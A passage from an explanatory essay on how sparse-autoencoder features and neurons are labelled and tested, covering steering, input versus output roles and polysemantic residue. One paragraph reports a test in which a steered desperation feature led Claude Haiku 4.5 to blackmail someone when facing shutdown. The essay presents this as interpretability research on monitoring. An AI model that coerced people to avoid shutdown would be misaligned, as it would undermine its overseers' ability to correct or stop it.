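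The five Texas swaps change the substituted place but keep the question the same. Together they are strong evidence that the model has a step where the identity of a place determines which capital it names. They give much less evidence about the other inputs that activate the "Texas" features. In an August 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B also goes through "Texas" features on its way to "Austin", again alongside a shortcut. This makes it less likely that the route is unique to Claude. But the review also describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", records of what happened on one prompt, and notes that they don't directly show how a model stores facts in general.

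The published successes are also a selected group. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the cases they present as a biased sample. That doesn't weaken the result for Dallas, but we shouldn't treat such cases as a random sample of what the researchers could have tested.

### Whether a feature's meaning is its effect

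The argument so far assumes that a label should describe what makes a feature fire. Someone might instead hold that a feature's meaning is its effect on the output. Steering would then measure that meaning directly, and it wouldn't matter that the coffin feature fires on coffins.

This is a coherent way to use labels, and researchers already write some labels like this, such as "say Austin". But it changes the claim, because most people would take "references to coffee" to describe the text on which the feature fires. Anyone using the feature to detect a subject in a model's activity would depend on that reading. Durmus and colleagues caution that there is no inherent reason for the contexts in which a feature fires to match its effect on the output. An effect label also needs testing on more than one kind of prompt. Suppressing the coffin feature also removed the word "coffin", so "coffee"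 is incomplete even as a description of effects.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues for requiring both sides. Freiesleben's definition says that part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

- **Coactivation:** the part activates when the model receives instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the role of the concept in the model's prediction.

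Under Freiesleben's definition, a part of a network represents addition, for example, if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems without it. Freiesleben developed the definition mainly with image classifiers in mind, where researchers often had only evidence of coactivation. In one network, up to 37 units matched the concept "airplane", but removing units of this kind reduced the network's performance on the related class by only about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence against the claim that such units represent the concepts they match.

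Relying on manipulation alone is also a problem, as one of Freiesleben's examples helps to show. Researchers can find a direction for "basketball" by training a simple classifier to separate a model's activations on images with basketballs from those on images without them. They then add or subtract the direction and see whether the model's predictions change. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the images, the direction may represent "orange" instead. Adding it could make the model more likely to predict a basketball whichever concept it represents, so a successful manipulation wouldn't tell us which one the researchers had found.

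Ronge and colleagues adopt the two conditions as a working hypothesis, under which an SAE feature is interpretable if it reliably activates in response to a human concept and manipulating it changes the corresponding concept in the output. Requiring both is clearly better than relying on steering alone. For example, the coffin feature's label fails the coactivation condition because the feature can fail to activate on the word "coffee" itself.

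But the coactivation condition, taken literally, requires only that a feature fire on instances of the concept, even if it also fires on everything else. In the terms used above, it tests label recall and ignores label precision. A feature that fired on every token would satisfy it for every concept. The label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences does well on both conditions even though it leaves out photography. To choose between a narrow label and a broader one, we also have to look at firings that the narrow label doesn't cover.

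A direction can even pass both tests without contributing to the model's normal computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and others (2024), which is easier to see in a toy version where an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). The number a is 1 for text about coffee and 0 for other text, but later layers ignore it. Later layers respond to b, but b is 0 on all ordinary text. The direction d = (0.71, 0.71) has a length of about one. On ordinary text, the amount of d present is 0.71a, so it perfectly tracks whether the text is about coffee.

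Suppose we take the amount of d in the activation for a text about coffee and copy it into the activation for a text about something else. This adds about (0.5, 0.5) to the second activation, so b rises from 0 to 0.5 and the output changes. A researcher would see a direction that is active only on coffee and that changes the output when we intervene on it. But on ordinary text, information about coffee never reaches the output through this direction, so the intervention changed the output through a route that the model doesn't otherwise use.

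The toy case is relevant to an inference Anthropic made when it announced its work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The company wrote that manipulating features had shown that they causally shape the model's behaviour, and that they were therefore likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. The experiments directly support the causal claim, since changing a feature changed the behaviour. The claim about representation also depends on the model using the feature in a similar way when nobody is intervening. That may well be true of many features, but successful steering doesn't establish it.

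*Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, cites the work by Makelov and others as a warning. It argues that researchers making causal claims should list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For a label based on steering, an obvious assumption to list is that no plausible rival label would have predicted the same output.

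### Steering for control alone

People who only want to change a model's behaviour may not care whether a label is right. Ronge and colleagues recommend putting less emphasis on interpreting internal representations and more on reliably predicting and controlling output. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a feature can remain useful for control after its interpretation has failed. For example, when Durmus and colleagues amplified a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" in Claude 3 Sonnet, they measured lower scores for several social biases, including a 17% fall for age bias. Those measurements would hold even if the label were wrong.

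The objection is right about the measured effect, but controlling a model usually involves more than measuring one effect. Developers normally use labels to choose among tens of thousands or millions of features, and to decide where to look for side effects. A developer who suppressed a feature labelled "references to coffee" and then checked only conversations about drinks could miss that the model now avoids the word "coffin" in obituaries.

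One successful intervention also does not guarantee control elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, notes that researchers can identify and causally validate a mechanism without being able to control the corresponding behaviour reliably, and that an intervention may not transfer to another model or setting. Evidence for control therefore has to come from the range of tasks on which people intend to use the intervention, whether or not the feature has a good label.

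If the label doesn't matter, there may also be little reason to steer with an SAE feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two ways of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. The first builds a steering direction from differences between average activations, without an SAE or feature labels. The second does much the same with SAE features. The first method controlled the output better, scoring 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, compared with 42.3 for the SAE method. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be the whole cause of the gap.

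## What a feature responds to and what it promotes

A feature's encoder and decoder have separate weights. The encoder and the layers before it determine the feature's input role, or what makes it fire. The decoder direction and the layers after it determine its output role, or how its firing affects later computation and the output. Most labels describe the input role because labellers work mainly from text on which the feature fires, whereas steering tests the output role. A label can therefore describe one role correctly but omit or misdescribe the other. *A Weight-Based OOC Explanation of SAE Features* (2026) similarly objects that asking when a feature activates addresses only half of the problem.

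*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes the concept of war when amplified. "Business competition" is a fair label for the input role and "war" for the output role, but only the two together point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who labelled the feature "business competition" and then steered it might discard the label, even though it correctly described the firings. If they labelled it "war" after steering and used it to search for text about war, they would mostly find business news.

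### Separate tests for the two roles

Testing labels against both inputs and outputs goes back at least to Huang and colleagues. They checked when a neuron fired and whether it carried the concept in its label through to the output, drawing on an earlier distinction between information a model encodes and information it uses.

The second check copies a value from one run of the model into another. Suppose a neuron is labelled "years", and the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher runs the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, records the neuron's value, and puts that value into the original run. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001.

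Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had such an effect, so they also changed groups of neurons. On most tasks, changing the neurons picked out using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as changing neurons chosen at random. Changing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. The labels were little help in deciding which neurons to change, but many of them were wrong about when the neuron fired, so we can't tell from this result whether accurate input labels would have done better.

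Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran tests of both kinds on SAE features. They compared three sources of material for a label:

- **MaxAct** uses the top-activating examples, as most labelling does.
- **VocabProj** uses the 50 tokens that the decoder direction most promotes and the 50 that it most suppresses.
- **TokenChange** clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random passages and uses the 20 tokens whose logits rise most on average and the 20 whose logits fall most.

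GPT-4o mini then turned the material into a label. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The label passed if the feature's average peak activation was higher in the first five.

In the output test, the researchers steered the feature at four strengths, two of them negative, and had the model continue three openings, such as "I think", at each strength, which gave 12 short texts. They made two more sets by steering two random features. A judge model then picked the set that best matched the label, and guessing would make it right a third of the time. For a feature labelled as urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions, the correct set included texts about an opioid epidemic and an invasion of worms in a barn.

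The sample contained 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, as well as 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test and then the percentage that passed the output test.

| Source of the label | Gemma-2, residual stream | Gemma-2, MLP layers | Llama 3.1, residual stream | Llama 3.1 Instruct, neurons |
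|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, material pooled | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

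The gap between the input and output tests was clearest for neurons, where labels based on top-activating examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time but the output test only 36.9%. For features from Gemma-2's MLP layers, these labels scored 35.1% on the output test, give or take about two points, so the judge may have done no better than guessing.

The score of 49.2% also includes correct guesses. If the judge recognises the right set in a share k of cases and guesses among three sets in the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/3, so 49.2% corresponds to recognising about 24% of the sets. Combining all three labels raised the score to 66.9%, which corresponds to recognising about 50%.

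Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that MaxAct does best on the input test and the other two methods do best on the output test. The input result holds throughout the table, but in Llama's residual stream, MaxAct labels beat VocabProj on the output test by 71.8% to 64.2% and practically tied with TokenChange. In GPT-2's residual stream, all three methods scored between 42.8% and 44.1%. How much an input label reveals about a feature's output role seems to depend on the model and the kind of feature.

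Combining the methods usually helped on both tests. For Gemma-2's residual stream, pooling their material beat the best single method by ten points on the input test and about eight on the output test. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare pooled labels with joined ones, they suggest that part of the gain on inputs may come from length, since a longer label makes it more likely that one of the five sentences contains a trigger.

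Both tests can pass an imprecise label. A feature that fires on all citrus fruit could pass the input test with "lemons" or "fruit", because sentences based on the label only have to cause some firing, and the comparison sentences are unrelated to the label. The output test compares text from steering the feature with text from steering random features, so "coffee" and "hot drinks" might both pass for the same feature. The scores show that labels often miss a role completely, but not how many labels describe a role exactly.

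Newer labelling models have improved labels' input scores more than their output scores. He et al. ran the same two tests on labels for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Replacing the default labels with GPT-5's raised the input score from 62.7% to 77.0% in one layer and from 70.3% to 86.3% in the other. The output score rose from 62.7% to 63.3% and from 57.3% to 64.0%. Their own labeller, which uses the decoder direction, reached output scores of 71.0% and 72.3%. We would expect this pattern if a labeller that is better at interpreting a feature's firings can still lack information about the feature's effect on the output.

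The tokens a feature promotes can help researchers find text that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features in Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning they never fired in its sample of text. For each feature, they wrote up to 1,600 prompts based on the tokens it promoted or suppressed. Of the residual-stream features, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1% of those from MLP layers. With so many prompts per feature, a single firing is weak evidence that a feature responds to the same thing it promotes.

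### Detecting a word and making the model write it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly influence what the model writes. They first list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that also appear in this list. A feature that both fires on and promotes "primary" therefore scores highly.

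For the output score, they steer the feature on the neutral opening "In my experience," and find whichever of the 20 tokens then ranks highest as the next word. They calculate

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracket is almost one, so the score is close to the rise in the token's probability. Four of their features in Gemma-2-2B show how differently the scores can combine:

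| Promoted word | Layer | Input score | Output score | What the model wrote under steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "primary" | 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | "school", over and over, at high strength |
| "hair" | 22 | 0 | 0.81 | a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair |
| "contact" | 18 | 0.87 | 0.22 | "lenses", repeatedly |
| "mission" | 20 | 0.87 | 0.30 | "statement", repeatedly |

The label "primary" would correctly describe what the first feature detects. But steering it made the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write the word itself. Steering the "contact" feature had a similar effect with "contact lenses". A researcher who expected the labelled word in the output would count these as failures, although the labels describe well what makes the features fire.

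Arad and colleagues measured both scores for 100 random features in every layer, for a total of 2,600 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between usually scored low on both. Only a few features scored high on both.

A feature with a strong output role can still have a consistent trigger. The input score compares what a feature fires on with what it promotes, so it mixes the two roles. A feature that promoted "hair" and fired on every word that usually comes just before it would have a consistent trigger but an input score of zero. Arad and colleagues found that features seldom both fire on the words they promote and make the model write those words. A label such as "hair" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that the feature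 detects the word or helps produce it.

They also showed that the output score helps people choose features to steer. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, they dropped features in Gemma-2-9B with output scores below 0.1. The average result was then 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the benchmark's original report. They base their claim of a two- to threefold improvement on this comparison. But their rerun without the filter had already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter raised the results by a factor of only about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. They conclude that what activates a feature does little to predict how well it will steer.

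### Two features for "green"

The tokens a feature promotes don't always reveal its output role either. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a May 2026 Anthropic research note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner, describes two features that fired when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. They were in similar middle layers and fired on the same token of the prompt. Both had top-activating examples about green in computer code, and the tokens they promoted most were all related to green, so anyone would probably have labelled both features "green".

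Suppressing feature B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing feature A left the answer unchanged. Feature A mainly influenced later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in software. Feature B influenced later features for colour names in various languages and in code, including one for saying "green".

If feature A is about green as a code, suppressing it should affect the model's answer when somebody asks for the code. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The label "green" gives no reason to expect feature A to affect this question but not the one about grass.

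To rank the downstream connections, the researchers used a measure that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers. It begins with the virtual weight V between two features, which measures how strongly the first one's decoder writes along the direction that the second one's encoder reads. In a cross-layer transcoder, the calculation first adds up the first feature's decoder directions for the layers in between:

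V = (sum of the first feature's decoder directions) · (second feature's encoder)

Virtual weights alone are misleading because they can be large between features that never fire together. A later paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens for this reason. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) corrects for it with statistics on how the features fire. If a is the first feature's activation and t is the second's, then

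TWERA = V × E[a t] / E[t]

where E is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the first feature's average activation, with most weight on the tokens where the second feature fires strongly.

For example, suppose a "green" feature has a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "say green" feature, and the "say green" feature fires on two tokens, at strengths 1 and 3. If the "green" feature's values on those tokens are 4 and 8, their average weighted by the "say green" strengths is (4 × 1 + 8 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 7, and TWERA is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. If the "green" feature also has a virtual weight of 2 to a feature about frisbees, but those two features never fire on the same token, their TWERA is zero despite the larger virtual weight.

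Ameisen and colleagues found that the measure can rank a connection highly even when the virtual weight is tiny, because the features often fire together. It also handles inhibition poorly and leaves out influence that travels through attention. It suggests what a feature might do, but confirming that still requires an intervention.

To see whether TWERA helps more generally, the Anthropic researchers collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike by the usual descriptions, but suppressing only one of them changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 different information about the features and asked it to rank them from most to least likely to be the one that mattered. The score is the normalised rank of the correct feature:

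(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Given only the examples, Opus did little better than chance. Its score is equivalent to ranking the correct feature 2.8th out of five on average, compared with third for random ordering. With all the information, the equivalent rank improved to about 2.4th. The researchers call the improvement modest and say the problem is far from solved. They tested only ten groups and chose them because the standard descriptions looked alike, so we can't tell from these figures how often ordinary labels mislead. Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results that a colleague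 shares at a lab meeting.

Examining the downstream features that a feature affects can also correct a mistake about what it responds to. When the researchers asked for the colour of a sapphire, three features looked related to blue, but only one of them changed the answer when suppressed. One of the others fed into features for encoding colours as amounts of red, green and blue. This led the researchers to reread its top-activating examples, which turned out to concern the three colours as a group, so "blue" would have been too narrow even as a label for its input.

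### Whether a label should have two parts

The obvious remedy is a label of the form "fires on X, promotes Y". The war feature would become "fires on business competition, promotes 'war'". Readers would know that a steering experiment tests the "promotes" half, and an error in one half wouldn't count against the other.

A label needs two parts because what a feature responds to often differs from what it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct (input) and VocabProj (output) labels by hand for 100 features in Gemma-2-2B, using labels that passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In 23%, the output label was more general, and in another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. In one of these pairs, the input label was about notable locations, organisations and events, while the output label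 was about self-reflection and purpose.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the same model. Among features with reliable descriptions of both roles, 70.7% had descriptions that weren't equivalent. The two studies classify the relations differently, so we can't compare their percentages directly, but both found a match in fewer than half of cases. Not every mismatch needs a second part, though. One of Gur-Arieh's pairs is "bird species and wildlife activities" and a description of birdwatching, and most people could use either.

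Liu and colleagues propose a third part, which explains how the two roles fit together. In their example, a feature fires on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". The third part would describe it as moving the model from cats towards affectionate language. A language model scores this explanation from 1 to 5 against evidence about both roles. Its decisions about which explanations were good enough agreed with those of two researchers on 95.0% and 92.5% of 40 features. This is some evidence that the model is a reliable judge, but people and language models may both favour an explanation because it sounds sensible. It is easier to check the separate claims that the feature fires on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute".

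Describing what a feature promotes need not take much computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labelling every MLP feature in Gemma-2-2B from its promoted tokens takes about 140 times less computation than labelling them from top-activating examples. A more thorough method, used by Liu and colleagues, takes far more. Their agent repeatedly tests and revises its descriptions, using an average of 758,000 tokens per feature. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,000 features would take about 12 billion tokens.

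Deciding what to put after "promotes" is harder. A list of tokens works for the "hair" feature but not for the two "green" features, whose promoted tokens look alike. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that features that aren't easy to express in words, such as those that track position in a text, are also hard to describe with tokens. Naming the downstream features instead can solve this, but any error in their labels would carry over to the new label. The effect may also vary with the prompt, so a single phrase could be incomplete.

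Merging both roles into one phrase makes a label ambiguous. A reader who sees the label "business competition and war" can't tell whether the feature should fire on a battlefield report. If it doesn't, the label will seem too broad, even though "war" was meant to describe the feature's effect on the output. A label that covers only one role avoids this confusion if it identifies that role, but it omits what someone with a different purpose needs to know.

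That omission matters most when people use labels to decide which features to monitor. In the same Anthropic note, researchers looked for features related to desperation that might lead Claude Haiku 4.5 to blackmail someone in a test scenario where it faced shutdown. Several candidates had similar examples and promoted tokens, and the label "desperation" would have fitted all of them. Only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that one produced blackmail when the researchers steered it.

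## Features that carry more than one meaning

Some features fire on or promote more than one kind of thing, so a label that gives a single answer for each is incomplete. Researchers train sparse dictionaries largely to avoid neurons that respond to unrelated things, but a feature can still have unrelated meanings after training. This leftover mixture is polysemantic residue. It often appears in the feature's weaker activations, while people write labels from the stronger ones. The exposure feature in Llama 3.1, which fires on both hazards and photographs, may be an example.

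An intervention on such a feature changes all its meanings together. A test that looks for only one of them will probably find it.

### Why mixed meanings survive sparse training

Bricken and colleagues gave an early argument that, even without superposition, a model can have a lower loss when one neuron carries two meanings. In their example, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text has four equally common patterns, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on pattern A, the model predicts perfectly after A, but the other three tokens are equally likely the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

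Training a language model to predict tokens can reward units that mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to minimise squared error instead, and Bricken and colleagues point out that under this objective a unit representing one concept can do as well as a mixed unit, or better. But squared error does reward mixing when two concepts tend to occur together.

Suppose an SAE has one feature left for two concepts, chess and Russian surnames. Their directions, u and v, are perpendicular and have length one, and each concept has size 1 wherever it is present. The concepts have little to do with each other in meaning, but articles about chess contain many Russian surnames. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the best single direction for the invented sample below is d = 0.8u + 0.6v. (It is the leading eigenvector of the matrix with 22 and 15 on the diagonal and 12 in the other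 two places.)

| What the token contains | Tokens per 1,000 | Feature's value | Squared error per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and a Russian surname | 12 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| Chess only | 10 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| A Russian surname only | 3 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Neither | 975 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that combines chess and the surname has a total error of 6. A feature for chess alone would have a total error of 15, because it would leave out the surname on 15 tokens. If the two concepts never appeared on the same token, the chess feature would be the best choice.

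A larger dictionary could give each concept its own feature and remove the error, but the sparsity penalty would still favour mixing. On a token with both concepts, two separate features each have a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ, while a single feature for the combination has a value of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ.

Recent research also suggests that the problem is hard to remove through training. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theoretical analysis in which Cui and others found that SAEs can't fully recover the true single-meaning features unless those features are extremely sparse. It also describes work by Mencattini and others, in which forcing features to have one meaning made the reconstruction worse and the code less sparse.

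The table also shows how a labeller can miss the mixture. In two million tokens, about 24,000 would have the top value of 1.4, all of them about chess. A labeller who read the top 20 snippets would reasonably write "chess". The 6,000 or so tokens with a Russian surname and no chess, perhaps in football reports, have the lowest values above zero, so the labeller would have to sample weak activations to find them. The label "chess" covers 22 of every 25 firings, so its precision is 0.88.

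### How steering hides the second meaning

Now steer this feature with a strength of 10. The new activation is

h′ = h + 10d = h + 8u + 6v

The intervention has added a large amount of chess and three-quarters as much of "Russian surname". Which of them shows up depends on the prompt. Suppose the logit of "chess" rises by the amount added along u, the logit of "Ivanov" rises by the amount added along v, and the logits of "football" and "Smith" don't change. With only three candidates for the next word, the model would behave as follows.

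| Prompt | Next word | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My favourite game is" | chess | 2 | 10 | 12% | 99.7% |
| | football | 4 | 4 | 88% | 0.2% |
| | Ivanov | −6 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| "Our new neighbour is called Mr" | Smith | 4 | 4 | 95% | 5% |
| | Ivanov | 1 | 7 | 5% | 95% |
| | chess | −6 | 2 | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

Anyone who ran only the first prompt would accept the label, because they would see the model switch from football to chess. The push towards Russian surnames was equally large on both prompts, but a surname is such an unlikely answer to a question about games that the push had no visible effect on the first.

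Scoring can also miss a feature's second meaning. If a judge model rates how much chess a steered text contains, a story about a chess tournament gets the top score whether the players are called Ivanov or Smith. To detect the second meaning, the judge would have to look for changes that the label does not predict, or at least compare the text with what the model writes when we add only u.

Ablation has the same weakness. On a token about chess with no surname, the feature's value is 0.8, so ablation subtracts 0.64u + 0.48v. This leaves part of the chess component in the activation and adds a negative "Russian surname" component where there was none. A researcher who measures only the fall in the probability of "chess" will still count the ablation as a success.

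A feature's residue can also lie entirely in its encoder. If this feature's decoder direction were u, additive steering would produce only chess on every prompt, and the surnames would appear only among the inputs that make the feature fire.

### Absorption and splitting

Sparse training can also change which cases a feature covers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names absorption and splitting as reasons learned features end up polysemantic, and cites work by Chanin and others.

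In absorption, a general feature stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific feature has taken them over. Let g be a direction for animals and s a perpendicular direction for what sets dogs apart from other animals. A token about a cat contains g, and a token about a dog contains g + s. An SAE with one feature for animals and one for dogs can rebuild both tokens exactly in two ways:

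| Arrangement | Direction of the "dogs" feature | "Animals" value on a dog token | "Dogs" value on a dog token | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s | 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| Absorbed | (g + s)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Training pushes an SAE towards the absorbed arrangement because that arrangement has a lower sparsity penalty and is no less accurate. The same would happen if the penalty counted active features instead of adding up their values, because the absorbed arrangement uses one feature where the other uses two.

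The "animals" feature now fires on cats and horses but not on dogs. Its top-activating examples are all about animals, so a labeller couldn't tell from them that dogs are missing. If dogs make up 30 of every 100 mentions of animals, the label "animals" has a recall of 0.70, so it is too broad. Steering wouldn't reveal the gap, because the feature's decoder direction is still g. If we turn the feature up, the model will write about animals, quite possibly including dogs.

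In a sentence about a dog, the "dogs" feature has a value of 1.41, which adds one unit of g (the general animal concept) and one unit of s (what is special about dogs). The "animals" feature is already at zero there, so ablating it changes nothing. That result could mislead us into concluding that the model doesn't use the general concept in that sentence. Labelling the "dogs" feature as only "what is special about dogs" would miss half of what it contributes.

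Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of one general feature. Bricken and colleagues observed splitting when they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. The five features in layer 18 of Llama with "coffee" or "cafes" in their labels look like examples of splitting, as do the three that fired on "Digital" in different spellings and contexts.

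Splitting makes an over-broad label more likely, though it doesn't give a feature a second meaning. Suppose a chess feature has split into three, for openings, endgames and tournament reports, which fire on equal shares of all chess text. If the labeller calls the openings feature "chess", the label has perfect precision but a recall of 0.33. Steering with the feature may well make the model write about chess, and a judge who checks for chess will pass the label. But someone who uses the feature to search for chess text will miss two-thirds of it.

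### Describing several meanings at once

*NeuronScope* (January 2026), a method for labelling neurons, argues that most labelling methods insist on a single description, which for a neuron with several distinct triggers produces a vague generalisation that captures none of the specific patterns. It also criticises methods that write a description once, or pick the best of several drafts, because they have no way to improve a description after finding errors in it. In the final stage of *NeuronScope*, an AI agent repeatedly revises the descriptions in response to the neuron's activations.

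The chess feature shows how a single phrase can be a poor label. A labeller who noticed both triggers but had to cover them with one phrase might write "games and surnames". If this phrase applies to 250 of every 1,000 tokens, it covers all 25 firings but has a precision of only 0.10. The label "chess or Russian surnames" covers the same 25 firings and nothing else, so its precision and recall are both 1.00.

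But a label with enough alternatives can fit any set of examples. Twenty phrases joined by "or" could describe twenty unrelated snippets perfectly and predict nothing about the next one. Each part of a combined label therefore has to predict new firings. Interventions can help test the parts if each has its own prompt, as with the question about games and the one about the neighbour.

It isn't always obvious how many parts to split a feature into. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) split a neuron's activations according to how the model uses them. For each important activation, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They group activations with similar connections into "modes" and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary, so two passages with nothing obvious in common can belong to one mode. One of their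 neurons has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

They studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and found that most have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest. Using descriptions written by their agents, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easy. Even for our mixed feature, the label "chess" would score well, because few random passages contain either chess or a Russian surname. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

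Intervening on a feature can also have different effects on different prompts even when the feature has only one function. Hoang and colleagues ablated the same SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B across many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. They distinguish features tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, from features that support an operation, such as copying. In one of their copying tasks, the model sees a string of random words followed by "enlarged", and has to produce "enlarged" when the string appears again. A feature that helps with copying will promote "enlarged" on this prompt and some other word on another prompt.

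These operation features mostly had scattered effects, as expected. Even the effects of features tied to facts usually spread over several directions, and few features in any group had effects that all pointed the same way. A list of unrelated words in the steered output is therefore only weak evidence of residue. It may come from a feature whose label should describe an operation rather than a topic.

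### Evidence that neurons mix meanings less than researchers thought

Several studies from autumn 2026 challenge the premise that a model's neurons routinely mix unrelated concepts. That premise has been part of the case for expecting some sparse features to carry more than one meaning, because an imperfect attempt to separate mixed concepts seems likely to leave some of them mixed.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". This makes the comparison with SAE features fairer, since a feature's value can't be negative. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

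In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. The neurons are the same, so the rise must come from better tools and a different standard.

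Some features that seem to have several meanings can turn out to have one, once someone finds what their apparently unrelated inputs have in common. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect, which supports this description. Cammarata also found a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

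Shone and Dunlap give a similar example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These topics have little in common, so a list of the neuron's inputs would make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John" to the model's prediction. The neuron's automatic description, which covers only when it activates, doesn't mention John. Their finding that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at once is therefore compatible with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

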